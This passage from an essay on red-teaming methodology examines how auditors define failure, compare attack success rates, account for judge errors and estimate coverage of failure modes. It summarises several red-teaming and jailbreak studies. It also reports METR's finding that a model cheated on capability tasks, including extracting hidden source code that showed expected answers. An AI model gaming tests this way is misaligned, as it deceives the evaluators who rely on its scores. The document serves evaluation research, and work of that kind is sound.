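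Kulesza and colleagues proposed that labellers sort examples into groups within each category. A labeller who isn't sure about newsletters can put them in their own tagged group and later move the whole group to another category. The researchers ran five experiments, including a controlled laboratory study, to examine how people's concepts changed and to test the method. People who grouped examples labelled them more consistently than people who had only the usual categories. The topic folders in AdaTest++ could serve the same purpose if auditors used them to collect borderline answers as well as clear failures. A precaution that takes less work is to have the auditor judge her first twenty answers again at the end, without seeing her original verdicts.

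### Looking first and defining afterwards

If people work out what they mean by failure only after seeing examples, an organiser could plan for that, which is roughly what Casper and colleagues recommend. They point out that much automated red-teaming starts with a classifier that already recognises the unwanted behaviour. But a developer who has such a classifier could use it to block bad outputs or remove bad examples from the training data, so the red-teaming adds less. They think red-teaming should include working out what the failures are. Their method is to explore the model's outputs, establish a measure of failure, and then use that measure to exploit the model's weaknesses.

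The researchers tested their method on GPT-3-text-davinci-002, an OpenAI language model, looking for prompts that made it state falsehoods. To explore what the model would say, they gave it openings such as "A weird fact:" and filtered its output to keep mainly claims of fact. They collected 80,000 sentences, grouped them by similarity, and drew 20,000 from across the groups so that common subjects would not dominate.

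In establishing their measure, the researchers chose to look only for obvious falsehoods. They asked paid workers to label each statement as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The workers had to judge what a typical person would know, regardless of what they knew themselves, so the claim that camels store water in their humps counted as true because it is a common misconception. The claim that the blue whale is the largest animal ever to have lived counted as neither, because the workers didn't think most people would know it.

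Two workers labelled each statement. The researchers counted a statement as false if one worker chose "false" and the other "neither", and as neither if one chose "true" and the other "false". In the resulting dataset, CommonClaim, 60% of the 20,000 statements are true by common knowledge, 22% are false and 18% are neither. The share of false statements would almost certainly have been lower if the researchers had required both workers to choose "false".

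To exploit the model's weaknesses, they trained classifiers on these labels, then trained another language model to write prompts whose completions the classifiers would label false. They repeated both steps using ChatGPT's labels for the same 20,000 statements, and again using CREAK, an existing dataset of about 11,500 true and false claims. CREAK's creators describe its claims as common knowledge, but they had not checked this with people.

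| Source of the labels | Judged false before the attack | Judged false after the attack | What the completions were like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers | 30% | 74% | Often garbled, sometimes political misinformation |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 76% | Violent or toxic, or strings of code-like nonsense |
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Violent or toxic, or strings of code-like nonsense |

The attack based on the ready-made data had a much higher success rate, but it had mostly found text that the classifiers wrongly labelled as false. The attack model had learned to score well on a measure that was a poor guide to what the researchers wanted. There was a warning sign before the attack, when the CREAK classifiers labelled 61% of ordinary statements as false, while people had labelled only 22% that way.

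The comparison supports using human labels more than it supports exploring first. ChatGPT labelled the same explored statements as the workers, and the resulting attack still failed. Its labels matched the workers' on only 54% of the statements, and it labelled as false only about a quarter of the statements the workers had labelled false. CREAK also differs from CommonClaim in its source, its smaller size and its lack of a "neither" label. A newer model than the ChatGPT of 2023 might give labels closer to the workers'.

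Even the 74% figure for the attack using human labels is less reliable than it looks, because it came from the same classifiers that guided the attack. In a test, those classifiers had recognised only 44% of statements that were false by common knowledge. Casper and colleagues judged which attacks had elicited falsehoods by reading random examples, and they ran each version only twice. One of the better examples mentions a "President Donald Trudeau", but several are fragments that are neither true nor false. Having the workers label the final completions would have been a stronger test.

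### When two success rates can be compared

Judges that make different mistakes on different models also make the models' attack success rates harder to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. The first is "conceptual coherence", which requires the two rates to be estimates of the same sort of quantity. The second is "measurement validity", which requires each rate to measure what it is meant to measure.

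They explain coherence with a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on the old drug survive for three, nobody can conclude that the new drug is better, however many patients took part. Red-teaming studies make comparisons like this more often than medical trials do. In one, Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for an established method called GCG. But they judged GCG on one answer to each request, while for their own method they generated 392 answers to each request (eight at each of 49 model settings) and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one.

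With 392 tries, an attack that has a 1% chance of working each time will succeed at least once in about 98% of cases. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. Most of the apparent advantage of certain settings came from the extra tries. A fairer comparison would have given GCG 392 tries too.

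Validity can fail even when the counting rules match. A judge makes two kinds of mistake: it misses some real failures, and it flags some acceptable answers. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real failures that the judge catches, and *f* the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags, then on average

measured rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B, which both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet the measured rate is 46% for A and 60% for B. Some arithmetic with the formula shows what must be happening:

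| For every 1,000 attacks | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 500 | 500 |
| Real failures the judge catches | 380 (*t* = 0.76) | 450 (*t* = 0.90) |
| Acceptable answers the judge flags | 80 (*f* = 0.16) | 150 (*f* = 0.30) |
| Failures counted | 460 | 600 |

System B looks much less safe only because the judge flags its answers more readily. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't prevent this, and neither does checking that the judge is equally accurate on both. People can correct for it by checking a sample of answers from each system separately to estimate *t* and *f* for each. Rearranging the formula then gives the true rate: *a* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*), which is 50% for both systems.

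The choice of judge can change which model appears safer. In a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, a rule-based judge counted 24% of attacks on Anthropic's Claude Haiku as successful and 40% of those on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

The requests may not match the definition either. The 160 requests that Chu and colleagues used were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that a full answer would clearly break it for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although answering a permitted request is not a failure.

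### One test, three scores

Tests of what models can do have the same problem with doubtful cases. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on its attempt to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one software task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

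| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three. Leaving out the cheating attempts made the interval very wide because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

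The runs that METR had trouble scoring are among the most interesting to someone looking for failures, because they show a model breaking the rules it was given. Such a run can count as a failed attempt in a capability test but as a successful find in an audit. METR also thinks the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the instructions may influence how many doubtful cases there are as well as how auditors treat them.

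### Fixed rules and open ones

A fixed definition of failure is useful mainly for comparison. To tell whether a new version of a model is safer than the last, a developer has to use the same target behaviour, threshold and policy for doubtful cases, and know the judge's error rates for both versions. Writing the rule before the test also stops anyone from adjusting it after seeing the results. A fixed definition may also help raters agree more often, though Ganguli and colleagues did not test this.

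A precise rule can still be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting every answer that contains the word "hibiscus". Two judges would always agree on the count, but it would have nothing to do with safety. The CREAK experiment is a less absurd example of the same problem, with clear labels and a high success rate. A fixed rule also excludes harms that the people who wrote it didn't foresee, which may be the ones the organiser most needs to hear about.

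An open definition lets auditors report such harms, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that starting without a definition requires a good deal of exploration and manual screening. The counts will also depend on who took part. If one group of volunteers reports twice as many failures as another, it may have found more problems, or it may just have a lower threshold for calling something a failure.

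Organisers can avoid some of this choice by keeping every answer, including those that passed. If they change the rule later, they can judge the old answers again by the new rule and compare the results on the same basis. Chouldechova and colleagues often could not correct published comparisons in this way because the studies had not recorded enough detail. Judging again also cannot supply answers to questions that nobody asked under the old rule.

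An open definition seems better for a first look at an unfamiliar model, because a rule written in advance can only reflect what its writers already expect. Once the same kinds of failure keep appearing, the organiser can write a rule for them and apply it unchanged to later versions. The library could count its assistant's false statements the same way every year and give auditors a separate page for anything else that bothers them. If several auditors describe problems involving patrons with little English, next year's rule should cover those problems.

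## Failures auditors write themselves and failures they come across

The library's assistant can give a bad answer to a question Owen made up, a question in last month's log, or a question from a patron who later complains at the desk. All three count the same under a fixed definition of failure, but they support different conclusions about how the assistant treats the public.

When an auditor writes the prompt that causes a failure, she shows only that the failure is possible. Owen chose his question about his neighbour's loans for what it might expose, so the library can't learn from it how often, if ever, patrons ask such things.

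Auditors can also use a random sample of real questions to estimate how often failures happen. If the library draws 1,000 questions at random from its log and finds 12 bad answers, the estimated failure rate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 2.1%. This estimate applies to the period the log covers, provided the reviewers recognise the failures they read.

Many discovered failures don't come from a random sample. A tool like AdaTest puts the most likely failures at the top of its list, and a complaint reaches the library only when someone is annoyed enough to make it. A failure rate depends on how the tests were chosen, not on who wrote them. The counts by source in the AdaTest++ study, for instance, show who or what wrote the failing tests, but not how often users would run into such failures.

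### From a hundred tests to a rate in use

Suppose Owen writes 100 questions about doses of medicine, and the assistant fails on 40 of them. The log shows that such questions make up 0.1% of what patrons ask. Then:

rate in use = share of traffic × failure rate within that kind = 0.001 × 0.40 = 0.0004, or 0.04%

If the assistant answers 50,000 questions a year, it gives about 20 bad answers about medicine. Other kinds of failure would add to the total.

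The calculation assumes that the traffic share is right and that Owen's questions are typical of what patrons ask about medicine. The library can check the share by counting, although someone must decide which questions count as medical (a search for "medicine" would also pick up requests for medical thrillers). The second assumption is usually weaker. Owen wanted to make the assistant fail, so he named a drug and asked for a number, while most patrons may only want to know whether the library has a leaflet. Or they may word their questions so confusingly that the assistant does worse with them than with his.

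| Failure rate on patrons' own medicine questions | Rate in use | Bad answers in 50,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 2% | 0.002% | 1 |
| 40%, as in Owen's tests | 0.04% | 20 |
| 80% | 0.08% | 40 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 50 |

Without the assumption, any row of the table is possible. The rate still can't exceed the traffic share, because the assistant can't fail on more medicine questions than it receives, but Owen's 40 failures no longer show how far below that share the rate is.

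More tests of the same sort wouldn't help, because they would only narrow the estimate of the failure rate on questions Owen writes. With 40 failures in 100 tests, the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 50%, and with 400 in 1,000 it runs from about 37% to 43%. It would be more useful to have a librarian read all 50 or so medicine questions in the year's log, which might take an afternoon. Owen's tests would still have been worth running, since she learned from them which questions to read.

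### Paying people to beat a machine

The worst failures may be too rare to find by chance. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, imagine a program that sorts web pages into hate speech and harmless content and correctly classifies about 95% of each. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. A random sample of 20,000 pages would contain about 20 hateful ones, and the program would wrongly pass about one of them. Reviewers would have to read all 20,000 pages to find it, and they would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that the program had flagged.

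Attenberg and his colleagues instead paid people to submit the addresses of pages that such a program would get wrong. In the first version, workers waited minutes or hours for a person to judge their submissions. When the researchers showed them the program's classification immediately, many looked for the easy errors, harmless pages flagged as hateful, and some submitted random addresses and insisted that the program was wrong. The final version had a separate task for each of the two kinds of error and paid more, up to 50 cents, the more confident the program had been in its wrong answer.

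The researchers compared this with the usual check, in which reviewers read a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of the program's confidence score. For hate speech, 27% of the workers' submissions were errors, against 9% of the sample. For adult content, over 25% of submissions were errors, against 16% of the sample. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the program had been completely confident that an offensive page was harmless, whereas the errors in the sample were mostly near misses.

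None of these percentages is the program's error rate in use. The sample over-represented pages the program was unsure about, so even its 16% was far above the natural rate. A company that knows what share of all pages falls into each band can weight the sample's results to estimate an overall rate, but it has no such weights for the workers' submissions. Those submissions are strictly discovered failures, since the workers didn't have to write the pages, but the workers searched for the worst cases and were paid according to how bad the cases were.

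The errors the workers found had patterns that a classifier could learn, since a new one trained on some of them did well on the rest. It did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and a classifier trained on the sample did poorly on the workers' errors. The two searches had found different errors, partly because the sample favoured uncertain cases while workers were paid more for confident ones.

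### How trying to break a model changes the questions

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment on what happens when people write questions to defeat a model. Crowdworkers read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions whose answers were in that passage. Some tried to fool the model BERT, some tried to fool another model, ELECTRA, and the rest had no model to fool. All received the same base pay, and those with a model earned a bonus for each question it got wrong. The experiment involved 984 people, including those who checked the questions.

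The table compares three equal-sized sets of questions about the same passages, including those from workers with no model and from workers trying to fool BERT.

| First word of the question | No model to fool | Trying to fool BERT, random selection | Trying to fool BERT, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

Workers trying to fool BERT asked fewer questions about dates and people, even counting their failed attempts. Kaushik and colleagues suspect that BERT was good at these questions and that workers noticed and switched to other kinds.

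BERT's scores give another reason not to treat purpose-written questions as typical. Its answer exactly matched the correct one for 73% of unseen questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real searches that had also supplied its training data. The figure was 30% for questions from crowdworkers trying to fool it, and 33% for questions from crowdworkers who had no model to fool. Most of the drop therefore came with the switch from searchers' to crowdworkers' questions, and very little from the intention to fool the model.

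The drop has other causes too. BERT had been trained on questions like the searchers', and the researchers kept only passages on which somebody had made it fail. Still, an auditor who writes neutral questions can't assume her failure rate will match the public's.

The study mainly tested whether questions written to fool a model make good training material. Training on them helped models answer other questions of that kind. But on 12 other collections of questions, training on ordinary questions from crowdworkers usually worked better. For BERT, it worked better on nine of the 12, and by more than ten percentage points on six. The models are now very old, and training is a different use from auditing, but the result fits the other evidence that questions chosen to beat a model don't represent questions in general well.

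### What users notice

Some failures come to light without anyone testing for them. In 2024 a widely used chatbot interrupted an academic conversation about elder care to call its user "a stain on the universe" and tell the user to die. This establishes more than a purpose-written test would, because the user was not trying to provoke the chatbot. But a single report doesn't include the total number of conversations, so it can't show whether such an answer occurs once in a million conversations or once in a billion.

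Researchers call it "everyday algorithm auditing" when people notice harmful behaviour in a system they use, look into it and warn others. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) argue that experts can test only the hypotheses they think of, whereas users live in places where experts don't and see effects that experts miss. The library's trouble with questions in clumsy English was one such effect.

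Users' attention is selective too. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) used think-aloud interviews, diaries and workshops to study how people search for harmful behaviour. The social bias participants had experienced or seen around them strongly guided where they looked and how they interpreted what they found. *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems* (2024), summarising that study, adds that people often relied on second-hand knowledge and had cognitive biases. DeVos and her colleagues also found it invaluable for several users to interpret results together, presumably because one person may recognise what another has missed. The study predates the general use of chatbots, but there is little reason to think that people have since become better at noticing harms they have not encountered.

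The number of complaints about a failure therefore depends on more than how often it happens:

expected complaints = times the failure happens × chance that someone recognises it × chance that they report it

Suppose the assistant gives the wrong Easter hours to 100 people. If 60 of them find the door locked and a quarter of those complain, the library receives 15 complaints. If the assistant also tells 100 people what a neighbour has on loan, the library may receive none, because the people who asked got what they wanted and the neighbours never find out. An invented siege could also go unreported, because the pupil believes it.

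Complaints are a good way to find failures nobody had thought of, but ranking problems by number of complaints would put the ones users can easily see at the top. A small group of users will also file few complaints, even if the assistant fails them every time.

### Searching for realistic kinds of question

A developer preparing to release a model has no complaints or logs for it yet. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) try to find failures that ordinary users are likely to meet after release. They argue that fixed sets of test questions are too small to catch rare failures, and that automated attacks produce prompts so finely tuned that no user would type them. Their method searches for whole categories of question, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles."

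To keep the questions realistic, they collected 1.4 million from public sources, including chat logs and datasets of people's preferences between answers. A language model described each one in ten sentences about its topic, tone, style and format. The researchers then trained one small model to write plausible categories from these descriptions and another to write questions that fit a given category. The search has four steps:

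1. Generate a category.
2. Write one or more questions that belong to it and send them to the target model.
3. Score how badly each answer breaks a stated principle, such as "The assistant should not be sexist."
4. Use the scores to find better categories.

Rahn and colleagues tried two ways of doing the fourth step. One trains the category writer by reinforcement learning, using the score of the worst answer in each category as the reward. The other keeps the few questions that have drawn the worst answers, asks a language model what they have in common, and tries new questions that share some or all of those features. The researchers compared searches by the worst category each one found, based on its average score over 16 questions. Both methods did better than drawing categories at random with the same number of questions, 102,400. On a principle against AI supremacy, the worst random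 category for Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.9, against 11.7 and 10.9 for the two searches. The scale has no natural unit, so these scores show which search found worse answers but not how often the model failed.

Some of the categories look innocent. Llama predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked in Chinese for a long-range timeline of technology. Claude Sonnet 4 offered a string of sexist jokes when asked for funny names for women's courses. GPT-4.1 Mini recommended improvised blades when asked about prison survival tools. Predicting that AI will rule is arguably different from supporting it, so whether at least the Llama example counts as a failure depends on how strictly one reads the principle.

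Without a filter, the searches often found questions that openly asked for bad behaviour, so the researchers added one to remove them. The innocent examples come from filtered searches, but the numerical comparison with random sampling doesn't use the filter. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the method finds bad answers efficiently, but weaker evidence that it is as efficient when the questions are innocent.

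For the traffic calculation, the method makes it more plausible that the test questions are typical of their kind, but it doesn't show what share of traffic such questions make up. The researchers removed duplicates from their collection, which would distort any share calculated from it, and another company's users may ask about different things.

The search also favours categories with high failure rates, regardless of how much traffic they get. A category with a 40% failure rate and 0.1% of traffic produces as many failures in use as one with a 1% failure rate and 4% of traffic. Rahn and colleagues recognise that both matter, but their score rewards only bad answers within a category, so the search will tend to miss the second. It can also settle on narrow categories. One that led Claude Opus 4.1 to suggest fraud specified a list of exactly ten grey-market car businesses, with short descriptions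 and a minimalist style. Each condition may make a bad answer more likely, but it also reduces the number of users who will ask such a question.

### Multiplying human-written seeds

Auditors can also combine human ideas with automation by starting from failures that people have already found. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) did this for image generators, using 1,000 prompts from a public competition where people looked for innocent-sounding requests that produce harmful images. One prompt, "Friday Prayers", led a model to show only Muslims.

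The researchers identified seven strategies in the competition entries, such as coded language, negation and changing the place. Four language models then rewrote every seed using every strategy, and a program kept the four most dissimilar versions for each. This should have produced 28,000 prompts, but the models refused some rewrites, which left 27,650. The expansion took about 12 hours once the system was ready. Five image generators then drew a picture for each prompt, and three programs checked the pictures: NudeNet for nudity, the Stable Diffusion safety filter for sexual content, and Q16, which also covers violence and hate.

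| Prompts | Flagged by NudeNet | Flagged by the Stable Diffusion filter | Flagged by Q16 | Different places named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written seeds | 41% | 15% | 18% | 58 |
| Machine-written, from seeds only | 40% | 3% | 17% | 186 |
| Machine-written, from strategies only | 51% | 2% | 12% | 130 |
| Machine-written, from both | 31% | 36% | 12% | 535 |

Two of the three success rates were lower in the expanded set than in the seeds, by a quarter and by more than a third, and the other more than doubled. Quaye and colleagues nevertheless describe the two sets' rates as comparable.

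The comparison is also uneven because the first row covers images that people had submitted to the competition as harmful, while the last row covers every image the generators produced. A lower rate in the last row is therefore expected. The low rates in the first row are more surprising, because they suggest that the programs missed many harms that people had seen. A program that judges one picture at a time would be unlikely to flag a picture of Muslims at prayer, since the stereotype appears only when every picture shows the same thing. The Stable Diffusion filter also flagged 41% of the images from expanded bias prompts and 40% of those from sexual ones, which is odd for a filter designed to detect sexual content.

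The number of places rose from 58 to 535, but the expanded set is 28 times as large as the original, and one of the seven strategies told the language models to change the place. Quaye and colleagues also report Shannon entropy, which rises with the number of places and with how evenly the mentions are spread among them. It rose from 5.28 for the seeds to 7.48 for the expanded set. If every place were equally common, the entropy would be 5.86 for 58 places and 9.06 for 535. The expanded set reached 83% of its maximum, compared with 90% for the seeds, so its mentions are spread a little less evenly over many more places.

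New places can expose new failures, such as a stereotype about a country that no competitor had mentioned, or repeat an old failure with a different name. The study counts flagged images and places, not failure modes, so it can't separate the two. Quaye and colleagues warn that a seed set without much variety may lead the machine to repeat or amplify its biases. If the library produced 28 versions of Owen's question about tablets, it would learn more about that failure mode but still nothing about patrons with little English.

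### When ordinary use is not enough

One objection to relying on ordinary use is that it misses rare, severe failures. In the hate-speech example, it took 20,000 pages to find one serious error. At a rate of 0.04%, library staff would have to read 2,500 logged answers, on average, to find one piece of bad advice about medicine, and by then a patron might have followed it. Rahn and colleagues also object that searching samples of real traffic catches failures only after they have happened.

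Past traffic is also a poor guide to what an attacker will do. If a certain question makes a model reveal private data, it hardly matters how many users ask it today, because someone who wants the data will ask it on purpose and may tell others how. A test written by an auditor is the right evidence here, since the auditor can try what an attacker would try.

Purpose-written tests have the opposite weakness because they depend on what somebody thought to try. Auditors looking for dramatic failures may overlook a dull one that affects hundreds of people a week. Attenberg and colleagues concluded from the lack of overlap between their two sets of errors that each method has its place. That seems right, because they help answer different questions, and which one an organiser needs depends on the decision she has to make.

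Owen's single question is enough reason for the library to cut off the assistant's access to loan records. But the library has to read a sample of the log to find out how often patrons get each wrong answer before it can decide whether its only programmer should correct the calendar or the advice on medicine first.

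## How much an exercise has covered

Suppose the library corrects its calendar, and a trustee asks how many other kinds of mistake the assistant makes. Nobody can tell from Marta's 24 failures, because they came from only two failure modes, and 240 failures from the same two modes would be no more useful. To judge coverage, an organiser needs evidence about failures that aren't on the list. One way to get it is to compare what different people found.

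### Different evaluators, different problems

Usability researchers, who study how easily people can use a program or website, have compared different evaluators' findings for decades. In *The evaluator effect* (2003), Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies in which several evaluators examined the same system by the same method. On average, any two evaluators agreed on about 5% to 65% of the problems, depending on the study. Both beginners and experienced evaluators disagreed, about serious problems as well as cosmetic ones. Following a strict procedure or watching users think aloud did not eliminate the disagreement.

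These percentages measure "any-two agreement", the number of problems both evaluators in a pair found divided by the number that at least one of them found, averaged over all pairs. In *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, Sauro gives an extreme example in which four teams tested a calendar program and found 162 problems, but only one that all four found. Two of the teams found 100 problems between them and had two in common, so their agreement was 2%.

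Sauro collected 33 published figures for agreement between evaluators, with a median of 27%. Agreement was higher when evaluators watched the same people use the system. He gives a median of 59% for nine such figures, but his table marks ten, with a median of about 51%. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Of the 93 problems they found, 20% were on all four evaluators' lists and 46% were on only one.

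Hertzum and Jacobsen blame disagreement between usability evaluators on vague goals, which lead evaluators to choose different tasks; vague procedures, which lead to anchoring; and vague criteria, which let anything count as a problem. These correspond fairly closely to an audit's instructions, seeds and definitions of failure. Two people auditing a language model may agree even less than usability evaluators do, since they can type anything they like.

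Low agreement between evaluators is not necessarily bad. Sauro points out that evaluators with different perspectives find more problems in total. High agreement could mean that the evaluators found nearly everything or that they all looked in the same places.

### Two auditors and their shared finds

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same reasoning works for failure modes. Suppose one auditor finds 20 and another, working independently, finds 15, of which five are also on the first auditor's list. The first auditor has found a third of the second's modes. If those are a fair sample of all the modes, she has found about a third of the total, which must be about 60. In general, if the auditors find *n*₁ and *n*₂ modes and share *m* of them:

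total modes ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The auditors have found 30 different modes between them, or half the estimated total.

Now suppose the organiser gives both auditors the same seed failures. They follow up the same ideas, and the number of failure modes that both find rises to ten.

| | Independent auditors | Same seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Modes found by the first auditor | 20 | 20 |
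| Modes found by the second auditor | 15 | 15 |
| Modes found by both | 5 | 10 |
| Different modes found | 30 | 25 |
| Estimated total | 60 | 30 |
| Estimated coverage | 50% | 83% |

With the seeds, the organiser learns about fewer failure modes, yet the exercise looks nearly complete. The model is the same in both columns, and the estimate fell because the organiser steered both auditors in the same direction.

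In the library example, Owen used Marta's brief and found two failure modes, as she had. If they were the same two, the estimated total is 2 × 2 / 2 = 2, which suggests that the audits found everything, although the assistant has eight failure modes. The estimate may be right for opening hours, loans and fines, but it doesn't cover subjects the brief left out.

Steering auditors apart has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. With their original briefs, Marta found two failure modes and Owen found five, with none in common, so the formula divides by zero. A standard correction avoids this by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result. It gives 3 × 6 / 1 − 1 = 17, more than twice the true total.

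Even when two auditors work independently, their findings usually overlap too much to give an accurate estimate of the total, because some failures are easier to find than others. For example, a model might have 60 failure modes, with each auditor having an 80% chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 40 hard ones. On average, each auditor finds 20 and they share about 13. Multiplying their two counts and dividing by the number shared gives an estimate of about 30 failure modes, half the true number.

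Some problems in the videotape study seem to have been easier to spot than others. Sauro's table gives the study's any-two agreement as 42%. If every evaluator had the same chance *c* of finding each problem, independently of the others, agreement would be about *c* / (2 − *c*), and 42% would imply a *c* of about 59%. About 17% of the problems on the combined list would then have been reported by only one evaluator, and about 13% by all four. The actual figures were higher, at 46% and 20%, as would be expected if some problems were obvious and many were hard to spot. The evaluators may also have differed in skill or in what they regarded as a problem.

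When auditors share a brief, it is therefore safer to treat the estimate as a rough minimum for the number of failure modes. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the number of modes that both auditors find. In the first example, four shared modes would give a total of 75, and six would give 50. To use the method, an organiser should have the auditors work separately, with the same scope but no common seeds. If they have already seen the same seeds, she can leave the failure modes in those seeds out of both lists, although the seeds may also have influenced the rest of the search.

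### Failure modes seen only once

Another estimate needs only one pool of failing tests. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next failing test will reveal a new failure mode:

chance of a new mode ≈ modes seen exactly once / number of failing tests

Suppose the pool has 200 failing tests and 12 of the failure modes appear only once. The estimated chance that the next failing test will show a new failure mode is 12 / 200, or 6%. This is because if we remove one test at random, the chance that none of the other 199 shows the same failure mode is 12 in 200.

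The result doesn't measure how many failure modes remain or how serious they are. The 6% could be one fairly common mode that the auditors happened to miss, or fifty rare ones.

The estimate assumes that the next failing test will come from the same kind of search as the earlier ones. Testing one topic in depth breaks this assumption. Suppose an auditor has 50 failing tests, with ten modes seen once, so the estimate is 20%. She then writes 150 variations on a question about public holidays that she had already asked several times, and all of them fail. The estimate drops to 10 / 200, or 5%. She seems much closer to finishing, but has learned nothing about any other topic. The workers in Anthropic's exercise who reused one template for different groups and letters would have had the same effect on that exercise's figures.

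An auditor who leaves each topic after one failure distorts the estimate in the other direction. Every failure mode on her list appears only once, so the estimate stays at 100% however many she finds. One partial remedy is to let her keep probing a topic but count only the first failure after each new idea.

The estimate is more reliable for a random sample of real questions. If the library found 12 bad answers among 1,000 logged questions, and three were each the only example of their kind, about a quarter of further bad answers to patrons would be of a kind the library had not yet seen. Twelve failures are too few for a precise estimate, but it would at least describe ordinary use.

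Neither estimate appears to be standard in red-teaming language models. Many organisers already keep the records needed for these estimates, but someone still has to sort the failures into modes.

### Deciding which failures are the same

How failures are sorted can change both estimates. Marta's 24 failing tests fall into two failure modes, each seen more than once, so the estimated chance that her next failure will be of a new mode is zero. If the library treated each public holiday as a separate mode, and nine of them appeared once, the estimate would be 9 / 24, or 38%. Similarly, for two auditors with lists of 20 and 15 failures and five matches, the estimated total would rise from 60 to 100 if a strict reviewer accepted only three of the matches. It would fall to 30 if a lenient reviewer counted ten.

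People disagree about whether two descriptions refer to the same problem. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators run usability tests and then match the problems they had found, first individually and then in teams. Ten experts matched the same problems independently. Overall agreement between evaluators was about 40% whoever did the matching, but individuals, teams and experts disagreed fundamentally about which problems were alike. Hornbæk and Frøkjær propose that researchers shouldn't assume a correct matching exists. Only one of the studies Sauro reviewed gave its method for matching descriptions.

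An organiser can't remove this uncertainty, but she can show how large it is by calculating the estimate once with broad failure modes and once with narrow ones. It would also help if the person matching the failures didn't know who had found each one.

### Instructions built from a grid

These estimates can show that failures remain, but not where to look for them. An organiser can also decide in advance which combinations of topic, harm and user an exercise should cover, then assign them to auditors. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried this at Google DeepMind with 227 red-teamers, who held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model.

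A program assembled each person's instructions from up to five parameters:

- a rule from the company's safety policy that the model should be made to break
- how adversarial the attack should be (low, medium or high)
- a use, such as searching for information
- a topic, which the red-teamer chose
- for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target

The 15 groups were four labels for race, three for gender and eight combinations of the two. Two rules and three levels of adversariality bring the total to 90 combinations, before anyone chooses a use or a topic. Each new parameter multiplies the total, and Weidinger and colleagues note that people can keep only a limited number in mind.

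The attacks were spread fairly evenly across the groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the researchers couldn't recruit enough red-teamers from those groups.

STAR compared its range of topics with those of Anthropic's 2022 exercise, a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and real conversations in which users had flagged a model's behaviour. A program pooled similar numbers of conversations from the four sources and sorted them by meaning into twenty clusters. The table shows the share of each source's conversations that fell into seven of these clusters, calculated from the published counts.

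| Topic of the cluster | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Racism | 2% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Personal and financial data | 3% | 13% | 0% | 1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 0% | 1% | 30% |
| Images and software | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

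STAR's conversations concentrated on the topics its instructions named. Its three largest clusters held 56% of the conversations, compared with 52% for Anthropic's three largest and 43% for DEF CON's. The grid gave the organisers more control over where people searched, and the range of topics wasn't much narrower than Anthropic's, but the search wasn't spread more evenly. Weidinger and colleagues claim only that coverage was comparably broad. The exercises used different people and models, and the clusters show what people talked about, including in failed attacks, not how the models failed.

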